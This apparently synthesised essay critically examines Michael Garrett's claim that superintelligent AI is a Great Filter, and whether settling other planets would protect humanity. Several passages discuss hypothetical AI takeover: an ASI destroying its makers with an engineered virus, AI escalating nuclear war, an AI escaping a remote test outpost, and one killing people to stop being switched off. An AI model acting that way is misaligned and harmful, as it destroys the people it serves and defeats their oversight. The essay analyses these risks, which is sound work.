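# Michael Garrett's call for AI regulation and settlement beyond Earth

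## Garrett's 2024 argument and his later account of the silence

Michael Garrett is a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester and a former director of its Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics. Part of his work is SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which largely means searching telescope data for signs of technology. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) is his paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses human ability in nearly every task. He argued that ASI may destroy civilisations before they settle a second planet, and that this would explain why astronomers have found nobody else. He therefore called for urgent regulation of AI and for humanity to settle more than one world. He wrote the paper for the 2023 International Astronautical Congress and published it in the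 journal *Acta Astronautica* in June 2024.

For about sixty years, astronomers have searched for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as narrowband radio signals, laser pulses or waste heat from enormous structures. They have found none, and this absence is called the Great Silence. It is puzzling because the Galaxy has around 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. If civilisations arose easily and lasted, some would have had ample time to make themselves obvious.

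In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed the steps on the path to colonising the stars: a suitable star system, the first self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals, humanity's present state and, finally, colonisation itself. Nobody seems to have completed the path, so at least one step must be far less probable than it looks. Hanson called whatever stops nearly everything along the way the Great Filter. Humans may already have passed the improbable step, but if it lies ahead, they will probably fail at it like everyone else.

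AI was a candidate for the filter before Garrett's paper, which added a timetable and a number. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed superintelligent AI with destructive goals among possible catastrophes, and Mark Bailey devoted a paper to the idea in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023).

### Two routes to ruin, and a lifetime of 200 years

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI, and later ASI, early in its technical life. He then describes two ways this could destroy them.

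One of Garrett's scenarios does not require superintelligence. Rival groups adopt AI to get ahead of each other and give it a role in weapons and real-time defence decisions. Its speed then escalates a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is global thermonuclear war, which would destroy the AI along with its makers.

The other route begins once an ASI exists. Garrett reasons that such a system would no longer depend on its builders, and that if it pursued computational efficiency, it might treat creatures that use up energy and space as a nuisance. It could then eliminate them, for instance with an engineered virus. He asks whether a merger of living beings and machines might give the ASI a reason to preserve biological life, but thinks this unlikely because bodies are fragile, process information slowly and are hard to maintain.

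Both dangers are greatest while everyone lives on one planet. Garrett thinks a civilisation spread over several worlds could survive losing one. But AI is advancing so much faster than spaceflight that he expects the catastrophe to happen before humanity, or any other civilisation, can spread out in this way.

To get from this story to a number he uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are detectable by radio at any one time:

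N = R · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

Here R is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the average number of planets per system that suit life. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and develops technology. L is the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. Astronomers know the first three factors reasonably well, and Garrett puts their product at about 0.1 a year. Nobody knows the next three, but he gives them a product of 0.1 as well, which he calls optimistic. This gives N ≈ 0.01 L, which means that one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every hundred years, and the number present at any moment is the number that appear within one lifetime. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 to 2. Radio telescopes see only a tiny patch of sky at once, so with one or two transmitters in the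 whole Galaxy, it is unsurprising that searches have found nothing.

In an article for general readers in The Conversation, Garrett gave a shorter lifetime, under 100 years. He counted from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his date for the arrival of ASI. With a lifetime of 80 years, the formula gives N = 0.8, less than the "handful" of civilisations he mentions in the same article.

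If civilisations die because dangerous AI arrives before they have a second home, they can try to control the AI or settle elsewhere sooner. Garrett asks for both in the paper's abstract and again in The Conversation, where he specifies that regulation should extend to military systems and that settlement needs more resources. In the paper's conclusions, however, he asks only for regulation. He writes there that ASI will probably arrive before settlement does, and ends by saying that the survival of consciousness may depend on "strict global regulatory measures". The conclusions arguably fit his reasoning better than the abstract does, since it is strange to urge a remedy that he expects to arrive too late.

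### Whether the silence points to AI

The problem with the calculation is that Garrett assumed L rather than inferring it from observations. He supposed that AI ruins civilisations within a century or two of their first radio signals, then checked that the resulting N is consistent with the searches. It is, but so are many other values. If life, intelligence and technology together occur on one suitable planet in a million instead of one in ten, a civilisation could transmit for ten million years and there would still be only one in the Galaxy on average. Garrett notes that biologists favour figures many orders of magnitude below his. He also does not calculate how large N would have to be before existing surveys should have detected something, so even on his own optimistic figures he gives no observational reason to prefer 200 years to 2,000.

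The silence is just as likely if life is rare as if AI destroys every civilisation. Bostrom points out that simple cells took about 1.8 billion years to give rise to complex ones, and that as far as anyone knows this happened only once. If that step or an earlier one is improbable enough, humans are probably alone in the Galaxy, and no civilisations need to have died to explain the silence. The silence is evidence against the view that civilisations are common, long-lived and expansive, so it makes both of the other explanations more probable, but it doesn't favour either over the other. Someone who thought rare life ten times as plausible as universal ruin by AI before learning of the silence should still think so afterwards.

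Another objection is that an ASI would still exist after wiping out its makers. It needs no air or food and could survive a very long voyage, so one might expect it to spread and astronomers to notice it. Gregory Lewis made this objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* in December 2012 ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI). He argued that since nobody sees such an AI, and none has wiped humans out, it cannot be the main part of the filter. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a Centauri Dreams response to Garrett's paper, raises the same puzzle.

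Garrett had seen the problem, and grants that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy. He then takes the absence of such machines as further support for his argument. Astronomers see no civilisations that span star systems or galaxies, so these must be extremely rare or non-existent, which suggests to him that something halts technical civilisations within a few centuries. But this restates the silence without explaining it. Nuclear war could be the cause, because it would destroy the computers along with the people. An ASI that has just released a virus has no evident reason to die. Garrett's explanation of the silence therefore rests almost entirely on nuclear war, which needs only AI well short of superintelligence, and very little on the more famous of his two dangers, an ASI that turns on its makers.

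In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev agrees with Garrett that AI may destroy civilisations early, but he places the decisive threshold one step later, when machines can mine, build, make repairs and launch interstellar probes away from the home planet with little help from living beings. Past that stage, he argues, probes are too cheap and too useful for every civilisation to refuse. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the Galaxy's disc in ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A civilisation might send probes simply as a backup. Doing so is rational whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it sets on its own survival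 and c is the cost of the probes. Many civilisations might still decide against it, but the argument requires only one to send them.

On this view, the silence means that probably nobody within reach, living or mechanical, has passed the threshold. Catastrophes caused by AI could explain this, but only if they also stopped the AI before it had built an industry in space. Rare life could explain it equally well, as Ivliev acknowledges. He also expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little waste heat. This weakens Garrett's appeal to the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations, since telescopes would miss quiet machines anyway. A search for small artefacts on the Moon or among the asteroids would be a better test, but astronomers have done little of this. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes the related point that a filter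 does not help explain the silence if it acts only after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes.

### What a strong filter would mean for the remedies

Even if Garrett was right that AI is the filter, his advice faces a difficulty, because a filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, including those that foresaw the danger. Bostrom stresses that a danger that merely destroys many civilisations cannot be the filter, since the lucky ones would go on to colonise the Galaxy. Humans have no reason to think they will be luckier than the rest.

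If 1 civilisation in 1,000 survives and half of all civilisations regulate AI, then out of 1,000 civilisations, 500 regulate and one survives. Even if the survivor is one of the regulators, regulation has succeeded at most one time in 500. The same limit holds for settlement, or for anything else that half of them try. Garrett's own figures imply that survival is much rarer. One new civilisation per century over five billion years, about half the age of the Galaxy, makes 50 million civilisations. If any survivor would have spread visibly and none has, the odds of survival are probably worse than one in several million.

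In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy compare the situation to a decision-theory puzzle in which a man flees to another city to avoid Death and meets Death there, because Death had foreseen his flight. A late filter that catches every civilisation must also catch those that try to escape it. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity should choose its strategy at random.

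Regulation could work more often if few civilisations ever achieve it. If only 1 civilisation in 500 regulates AI effectively and 1 in 1,000 survives, regulation could succeed up to half the time. Garrett could make this argument, since he thinks it probable that all technical civilisations will badly misjudge AI and doubts that worldwide regulation is achievable. But humanity would then have to do something that almost no other civilisation has done, and any civilisation that searched the sky with radio telescopes and found nothing could have given itself the same warning. Hanson was more hopeful, and thought that knowing about a filter ahead might at least help people improve their chances. Even slightly better odds would be worth having, but anyone who believes in a filter this strong should expect the obvious remedies to fail.

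### The detection window

Garrett has since explained the silence differently. In the September 2025 paper *Blink and you'll miss it*, he proposes that advanced civilisations may be abundant and long-lived, and that astronomers miss them because each is detectable only briefly before its technology advances.

The model treats a civilisation's technological level K as growing exponentially at a rate α. Human instruments can pick up only technology between a lower level, Kmin, below which signals are too weak, and an upper level, Kmax, above which the technology works in ways that nobody here knows how to look for. The time a civilisation spends between the two is

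τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming visible and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement is roughly twenty doublings, so the window between the two lasts about twenty doubling times. If technology doubles every 100 years, his figure for pre-industrial societies, the window lasts 2,000 years. If it doubles every 25 years, his figure for the mid-to-late twentieth century, the window lasts 500 years. A doubling time of five years, which he thinks reasonable for the early age of AI, gives about 100 years, and machines that double their technology every year would have about 20. The millionfold figure is a guess, but it affects the length of the window far less than the doubling time does. Raising it to 10^15 would make each window only two and a half times as long.

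He then replaces L with τ in the Drake equation, keeps the same optimistic factors, and again gets 1 to 2 detectable civilisations for a window of 100 to 200 years. In 2024 he had attributed the end of that window to a civilisation's ruin, but in 2025 he attributes it to a change of equipment. An empty radio survey is consistent with both explanations.

The model is based on one real case, Earth. In *SETI's blind spot*, a short symposium paper of July 2026, Garrett writes that a small number of powerful analogue transmitters dominated the planet's radio output from about 1930 to 1990, and that many weak digital devices have since taken over. He lists several things that could lengthen a civilisation's detectable window, including automatic beacons, pauses in development and the slow replacement of old infrastructure. The model explains the radio silence better than the rest of the Great Silence.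 A structure around a star gives off waste heat however advanced its builders are, which is why Garrett recommends looking for that heat. But if advanced civilisations are abundant, some should have left such traces already, and Garrett concedes that astronomers might have expected to detect long-lived relics by now. Hanson and Ivliev's question of why nobody has spread as far as the Solar System also remains open.

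Garrett calls the new idea a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with explanations based on rarity or self-destruction. He neither withdraws the 2024 argument nor repeats its prescriptions. He cites the earlier paper in passing in 2025, among works on whether people can keep control of AI, and does not cite it in the 2026 paper. The two accounts can both be true, since some civilisations could destroy themselves while others outgrow radio. But if long-lived civilisations are abundant, then AI does not stop nearly all civilisations from lasting, so it is not a Great Filter.

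In a March 2026 interview, the University of Manchester's *Science or just fiction* (2026), Garrett's favourite explanation for the silence is that others are out there but too far ahead for humans to detect with what he calls "stone age technology". He is also cheerful about AI as a tool for understanding the universe. But near the end of the 2025 paper, he wonders whether human intelligence will still be around to witness the discoveries he hopes for.

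The case for acting on AI therefore has to rest on the dangers themselves. Rare life, a short detection window and ruin by AI would all leave the sky quiet, and Garrett now favours an explanation that does not require civilisations to die out. Whether AI could draw armed rivals into a nuclear war, and whether an ASI would turn on its makers, depends on machines and governments on Earth, and both dangers would be just as serious if the Galaxy were full of radio signals. The silence does not show that AI is safe, either. Giving up the filter even strengthens the case for regulation and settlement, because there is then no reason to suppose that large numbers of civilisations have already tried them and died anyway. The limit of one success in 500 no longer applies, and each proposal can be judged by how much it would reduce the danger.

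## Whether settlements on other planets would protect people from AI

Garrett argues for settlement mainly because a disaster that destroys one world would leave the others. He adds that the survivors could learn immediately from what had gone wrong, and that researchers could study advanced AI at remote outposts without endangering everyone at once. These benefits all depend on an AI disaster staying on the world where it starts, and he doesn't estimate how much safer they would make people.

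### The older case for a second world

The survival argument for settlement is much older than Garrett's paper. In the 1950s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke warned that, on Earth alone, "humanity had too many eggs in one rather fragile basket". The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that people on a single planet were vulnerable to a supervirus, a nuclear war or a malevolent AI. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, argued in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017) that humanity could either stay on Earth until some event wiped it out or spread to other planets. This older argument covers any disaster that might strike Earth, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas Garrett's depends on AI alone.

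In a 2016 leading article, *Colonising Mars. For life, not for an afterlife*, The Economist dismissed the fear of extinction as "claptrap". It argued that extinction means killing everyone, which neither diseases nor wars do, and that Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. It also considered it ignoble for the best and brightest to run away from dangers that everyone else must face.

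Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks at Oxford, replied in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*. He agreed that natural dangers are small. An average mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans are more numerous and widespread than most, so their chance of natural extinction is probably no more than one in a million per year. But he thought human-made dangers were far more likely, partly because people keep inventing new ones and can aim them on purpose. Even a disaster that many people survived could leave them too weak to survive the next one. He also didn't think escaping danger was ignoble, since nobody blames Japanese villagers who move uphill to escape tsunamis.

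Sandberg and The Economist hardly disagreed about AI, the danger that matters most to Garrett. Sandberg accepted the magazine's point that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to attack one world and spare another. But he thought spreading out would still give people more time to respond, and that protection against disasters limited to one world was worth having anyway.

### How likely the second world is to fall too

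Let p be the chance that some danger destroys everyone on Earth, and c the chance that, if it does, people on the second world die too. Then

chance of losing both worlds = p × c

Suppose that p, the chance of losing Earth, is 10%. An asteroid that hits Earth would not damage Mars, so c, the chance of losing the settlement too, might be only 5%. That allows for the settlement happening to fail soon afterwards. The chance of losing both worlds is then 0.5%, compared with 10% without a settlement. If the danger is an AI that can reach Mars, c might be 95%, and the chance of losing both only falls to 9.5%. Sandberg wrote that a second world would at least halve the total risk, but this holds only if c is 50% or less.

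These figures are illustrative, and 10% is far too high for asteroids. By Sandberg's estimate, all natural dangers together have at most a 0.01% chance of ending humanity in a century. A settlement that gave excellent protection against them would therefore lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.01 percentage points, while one that gave very poor protection against a 10% danger from AI would lower it by 0.5. Settlement could do more good against AI than against asteroids even if it nearly always failed against AI. Whether it would be a sensible way to spend money on AI safety depends on what else the money could do.

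The best-known argument that c is high for AI comes from a 2012 conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk said rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats, and Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

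In Isaacson's version of the remark, AI is one more reason to go to Mars, but other accounts make it a reason why going might not help. In Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times report, Hassabis replies that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. UnHerd (2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who gives the line as "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars". Musk told Isaacson in 2023 that, with AI coming, getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", but Thiel says that by 2024 Musk had come to expect AI to follow people there. *Elon Musk is deluded about life on Mars* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that part of Musk's SpaceX share award depends on a Mars colony of a million people, so he still has a financial reason to try.

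The philosopher Toby Ord put the objection more carefully in *The Precipice* (2020). If disasters struck each settlement independently, he wrote, a growing number of settlements could keep humanity going indefinitely. But war, disease and tyranny are correlated risks, so a disaster in one place makes the same disaster more likely elsewhere. Ord thought the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept) was almost completely correlated, so that if it struck one planet it would probably strike them all.

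Several arguments support his view. Software can be sent through space at the speed of light, and a settlement would depend on computers for its air, water and power. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, October 2026), a study of what lasting settlements would need, lists shared software and command systems among the things that could cause both worlds to fail together. Settlers would also be much easier to kill than people on Earth. A breach in a pressurised habitat would leave them minutes to act, and a failure in their air-processing equipment would leave them hours or days. Garrett himself accepts that machines travel through space more easily than people do.

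Distance would help against his example, an engineered virus. A spacecraft is a natural quarantine, as Sandberg notes, and an infected crew would probably fall ill long before reaching Mars. But the ASI could then try another form of attack.

A danger shared by every world also limits how much protection more settlements can give. If ten worlds each had an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed every world, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, however many more worlds it settled. This limit bears on the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that preventing one catastrophe is worth much less if another is likely to follow soon. He argues that prevention would be enormously valuable only if humanity were passing through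 a brief "time of perils", after which the risk would fall sharply and stay low. Some people expect settlements on other planets to lower the risk in this way, but Thorstad doubts it. His case leaves out AI, although AI is one of the most likely sources of a disaster that reaches every world.

### Settlements that cut off contact

Matthew Rendall, who studies international politics, has replied to both Ord and Thorstad. He argues that a dangerous AI can spread by signal only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to keep humanity alive, and might refuse all contact. Others might give up modern technology or build their own superintelligence to guard them. Humanity would survive even if most settlements fell, as long as a few did not.

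Settlers elsewhere in the Solar System couldn't protect themselves by giving up technology, because they would need machines to breathe. An AI that can send a probe could also reach settlers who have no receiver. Probes are far easier to send than colonists, and existing spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down people living in isolation, and that settlers who saw an attack coming from so far away would have time to prepare.

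Whether an AI that had killed everyone on Earth would also attack settlers elsewhere depends on why it did so. If it killed people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, a distant colony with computers would be an obvious target. If it killed them for Earth's energy and materials, it might ignore a few thousand people on a moon of Saturn until it had a use for that moon too. In Garrett's account the motive is energy and space, and a small colony takes up little of either, so it might survive for some time.

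Suppose there were ten hermit settlements, each with a 10% chance of hiding successfully. If their fates were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived, and c would be only 35%. But their fates would not be independent if they all depended on one decision by the AI. If there were an 80% chance that it would hunt down and destroy every settlement, and their fates were otherwise independent, c would rise to 87%. Rendall is right that c could be well below 100%, but adding hiding places helps much less than the first calculation suggests.

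Isolation also conflicts with the rest of Garrett's case, because a settlement that ignores every message from Earth cannot find out what destroyed Earth. A settlement that keeps listening might learn not to build the same kind of AI, but that knowledge would not protect it from the AI that destroyed Earth.

### Outposts as test sites

The proposal to test AI on remote outposts has a similar difficulty. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes and spreads everywhere. With one site the danger is 5%. With four independent sites, the chance that at least one of them produces such an AI is

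1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

To bring the total back to 5%, each site would have to be about four times safer, with a risk of about 1.3%. Distance might make them that safe. The calculation also assumes that four sites mean four separate attempts. If researchers instead moved their work off Earth, the number of attempts would stay the same and the isolation might reduce the risk. But laboratories on Earth would have to stop and wait for the results, because if they carried on, the outposts would only add to the danger.

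The outpost would also have to send its results back to Earth. Sending software or designs would give a clever AI a way to influence people on Earth, and the communication delay of several minutes between planets would slow this down but not prevent it. Researchers who want to keep an AI off the network can do so in a building on Earth, where others can inspect their work much more easily.

### War between nations on Earth

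Distance should help more against the other danger Garrett describes, a nuclear war that AI escalates, because such a war might leave no machines able to pursue the survivors. The philosopher Ian Stoner had objected that people would take war with them to Mars. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb replied that they might, but that a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily break out on Mars too.

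Even so, c would not be close to zero. A settlement that belonged to one of the warring countries could be a target, and war could end the launches it relied on for medicines and spare parts. The settlement might also fail for reasons unrelated to the war. For the sake of argument, Gottlieb gives a Mars colony a 30% chance of success, which he calls conservative. With that figure, c would be 70% even if the war never reached Mars, and a 10% chance of losing Earth would mean a 7% chance of losing everyone.

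The Economist's objection is also stronger here. A nuclear war might kill billions of people without killing everyone, and if people survive on Earth, a settlement is not needed to prevent extinction. A settlement might still help the survivors. In *We the Living*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) argues that if survivors had to go back to hunting and gathering, an advanced colony in space would benefit them all. The colony would need ships and supplies to spare, so it would have to be much more capable than one that could only sustain itself.

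### Dangers that settlement could add

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that settlement would make humanity less safe. Torres thinks the distances would prevent any common government from keeping the peace between worlds. Deudney compares a settled Solar System to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and expects that giant lasers could one day strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Even without war, according to the essay *How to make the future better*, the first country or company to seize the Solar System's resources could gain a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, then outgrow and dominate everyone else. The essay suggests that delaying widespread settlement might keep humanity's options open.

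Defenders of settlement have answered the fear of war. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) says there is no sign that the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres worries about are possible, while people already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on. This is a fair reply to Torres's most extreme examples, but Deudney's argument depends only on hydrogen bombs and lasers. Rendall has a better reply to Deudney, which is that distance makes war slow and difficult and removes many of the reasons for fighting, since countries that have little to do with each other, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, rarely go to war.

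Neither reply addresses the difficulty of controlling AI across several worlds. Inspectors could do little about a laboratory that took months to reach, and every independent settlement would add another government that had to agree to the rules. Even a small increase in the danger from AI could cancel the protection a settlement provides. With p at 10% and c at 95%, a settlement does more harm than good if it raises p above about 10.5%. If c were 5%, no increase in p could outweigh the protection.

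### Refuges on Earth

A refuge where some people could survive a global catastrophe need not be on another planet. Sandberg thought that refuges on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars. They would have normal gravity, plenty of water and, most of the time, breathable air outside. He also suggested that sealed, self-sufficient habitats developed for space would make excellent refuges on Earth. He counted Mars's isolation in its favour, as well as the fact that a refuge can help against dangers nobody has foreseen.

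Gottlieb argues that measures on Earth each cover too few dangers. A telescope that finds asteroids doesn't protect people from a pandemic, whereas a colony on Mars offers some protection against both. He notes that researchers have questioned how well refuges on Earth would work. But he concedes that he has not made a full comparison of costs and benefits, which would have to include alternatives such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons.

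Turyshev sets out how to make that comparison. A settlement built for safety must show a benefit against a specific threat, after allowing for its cost, the date when it becomes ready, the chance that it fails along with Earth, and what other measures could achieve. Leaving aside other benefits such as science, it is the better choice when

p × (q − e) > k

Here q is the chance that people survive in the settlement after Earth is lost, which is 1 − c; e is the share of the danger that the alternative would remove; and k is the extra cost of the settlement divided by the value of preventing humanity's loss. In Turyshev's example, k is 0.1% and the alternative removes half the danger. A settlement with a 90% chance of surviving is then worth building only if p is above 0.25%, and one with a 60% chance only if p is above 1%.

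Delay in becoming independent reduces a settlement's benefit further. If Earth has a 1% chance of destruction spread evenly over a century, a settlement with a 90% chance of surviving that destruction would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.90 percentage points if it were independent from the start. If it took 30 years to become independent, the reduction would be 0.63 percentage points.

For most of the dangers in the older case for settlement, there are strong alternatives. NASA has already changed the orbit of one asteroid around another by hitting it with a spacecraft, and stores of food and protected ways of producing it would help people survive a nuclear winter. Against a hostile ASI, however, a bunker would probably do no better than a colony on Mars, and possibly worse. The main alternative there is prevention, which Turyshev's comparison also includes. If c is 95%, then q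 is 5%, and a settlement fails the test against any cheaper measure that removes at least a twentieth of the danger. Rules or research that lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5% would protect humanity as much as a second planet would, and would also protect the people on Earth.

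## Whether settlement can come before superintelligence

A settlement able to survive an AI disaster would help only if it were ready before the disaster happened. Garrett expects the disaster to come first, because AI and spaceflight face different obstacles. AI is mainly a problem of computation, so it advances with data and processing power, and in theory it can improve itself almost without physical limits. Spaceflight has to overcome limits on energy and materials, a harsh environment and the weaknesses of the human body. In 2024 Garrett wrote that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades. He thought a self-sustaining settlement, one that could survive and renew its population and equipment without supplies from Earth, might take many decades or even centuries.

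AI has physical limits too, since it needs chips, electricity and data centres that take years to build. But engineers can copy a better program onto existing computers within hours, whereas Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only about once every 26 months. If a lander fails on arrival, its designers may have to wait two years to try again.

### How fast AI is advancing

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer,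 harder set of tasks. At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year. Between one opportunity to fly to Mars and the next, they would grow about 150-fold, from 27 hours to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work.

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but some forecasters expect the consequences soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters behind the update think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

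The forecast relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Success at software also does not guarantee success at everything else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

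If they are right, there may be more time, particularly before the war Garrett fears, because armed forces have to adopt AI before it can escalate their conflicts. Slow organisations would give less protection against an ASI that turned on its makers, because it might act before anyone adopted it. Building a settlement is also an open-ended task for large organisations, so whatever slows the effects of AI would probably slow settlement too.

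### Rockets, landings and slipping dates

Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing to carry people to the Moon and Mars, made rapid progress in late 2026. It first reached orbit on 28 September. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that in the next test, in November, Starship released 26 satellites and, after about 22 and a half hours, returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the spacecraft for the first time. SpaceX cancelled the booster's catch for safety reasons, so the booster came down in the sea, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026).

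To carry a heavy load beyond Earth orbit, Starship must first refuel in Earth orbit from other Starships. According to a March 2026 audit cited by Turyshev, a single landing by the version meant for the Moon takes more than ten tanker flights. At the time, SpaceX had not shown that it could transfer the very cold propellant between ships in orbit.

Astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, but nobody has landed there since 1972. NASA had planned a landing on its next crewed mission, Artemis III, but turned that mission into a test of the landers in Earth orbit (Chandra, 2026, *Artemis Rewritten*). NASA has scheduled the test for mid-2027 and the first landing for early 2028. It will choose between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's once tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

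Musk now plans to settle the Moon before Mars. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes his announcement in February that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought this might take less than 10 years, while a city on Mars would take more than 20. Reuters notes that in 2025 he still aimed to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that by December 2026 he hoped for an uncrewed landing there in five to six years and expected Starship to land on the Moon in late 2028. His date for Mars had slipped by about five years, during a period when the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts earlier.

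The Moon is quicker to reach, but it is a worse place to hide from an AI on Earth, because a radio signal gets there in just over a second and a spacecraft in a few days.

### From an outpost to an independent settlement

An outpost can last for decades without becoming independent. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but they still depend on supplies from Earth. If an AI destroyed Earth, an outpost like this would survive only until something essential ran out or broke.

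Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would have to add or replace about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per person every year. If the equipment came from Earth, the settlement would use an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity. Making the equipment locally would raise this to 19.5 megawatts, because the settlers would also have to power their factories. They would need less cargo but have more machinery to maintain.

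Bringing everything from Earth would be slow. Turyshev allows 30 tonnes of equipment per person. With some initial food and air, this would require 1,529 deliveries of 20 tonnes each. Even with 100 successful deliveries at every launch opportunity, the first and last would be more than 32 years apart. Ships that could land 100 tonnes would reduce this to six and a half years, but the robotic landers that have reached Mars so far carried only about a tonne. If each ship also needed ten tankers, 100 deliveries per opportunity would require about 500 launches a year. There were 286 orbital launch attempts worldwide between January and 5 December 2026.

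If the settlers made nine-tenths of their equipment themselves, 179 deliveries would be enough, and ships could make them in two opportunities. But the settlers would then have to produce 27,000 tonnes, and about 5% of their equipment would wear out each year. Factories making 1,000 tonnes a year would never reach the target, since the total would level off at just under 20,000 tonnes, where losses equal production. At 3,000 tonnes a year, they would reach it in about 13 years.

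The last imports are the hardest to replace. In another of Turyshev's examples, a factory makes 100 tonnes of goods a year and reduces total shipments over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Once the factory is fully running, the settlers import no finished goods of that kind, but it still needs about 16 tonnes of ingredients and supplies from Earth every year. A settlement might produce plenty of steel and still fail because it lacks a sensor or a catalyst.

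### Pregnancy and partial gravity

Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on another world. Turyshev lists pregnancy, child development and later fertility among the open questions, along with the effects of lifelong radiation and partial gravity. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, and on the Moon 17%. In one experiment with mice, the lowest level that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67% of Earth's gravity. Turyshev warns against treating this as a threshold for humans, but the result is no reason to assume that Martian gravity is enough. A habitat with a radius of 224 metres, rotating twice a minute, would reproduce Earth's gravity, but the settlers would have to build and maintain that as well.

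If the first baby were born on Mars in 2040, which would be very early given Musk's latest dates, nobody would know until about 2060 whether people raised there could have healthy children. More computing power could not make that first child grow up faster, though animal experiments could give earlier clues. Young settlers could live there for decades without knowing the answer, but until it was known, their settlement would be an uncertain way to preserve humanity.

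Turyshev thinks credible aims for the next 10 to 20 years, given sustained investment, are habitats that can recover from failures, trial use of local resources and experiments with controlled gravity. Industry that can renew most of its own equipment would take several more decades. The point at which a population could continue without Earth "cannot yet be dated". Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for superhuman AI is 30 years too early, superhuman AI would probably still come first.

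### AI as a tool for settlement

AI might shorten these delays. Garrett observes that it is likely to be "a key tool" in the breakthroughs that settlement needs, and calls this ironic. This reliance on AI also weakens his call for settlement. If people need AI close to superintelligence to build an independent settlement, the settlement will be ready only after the danger has arrived.

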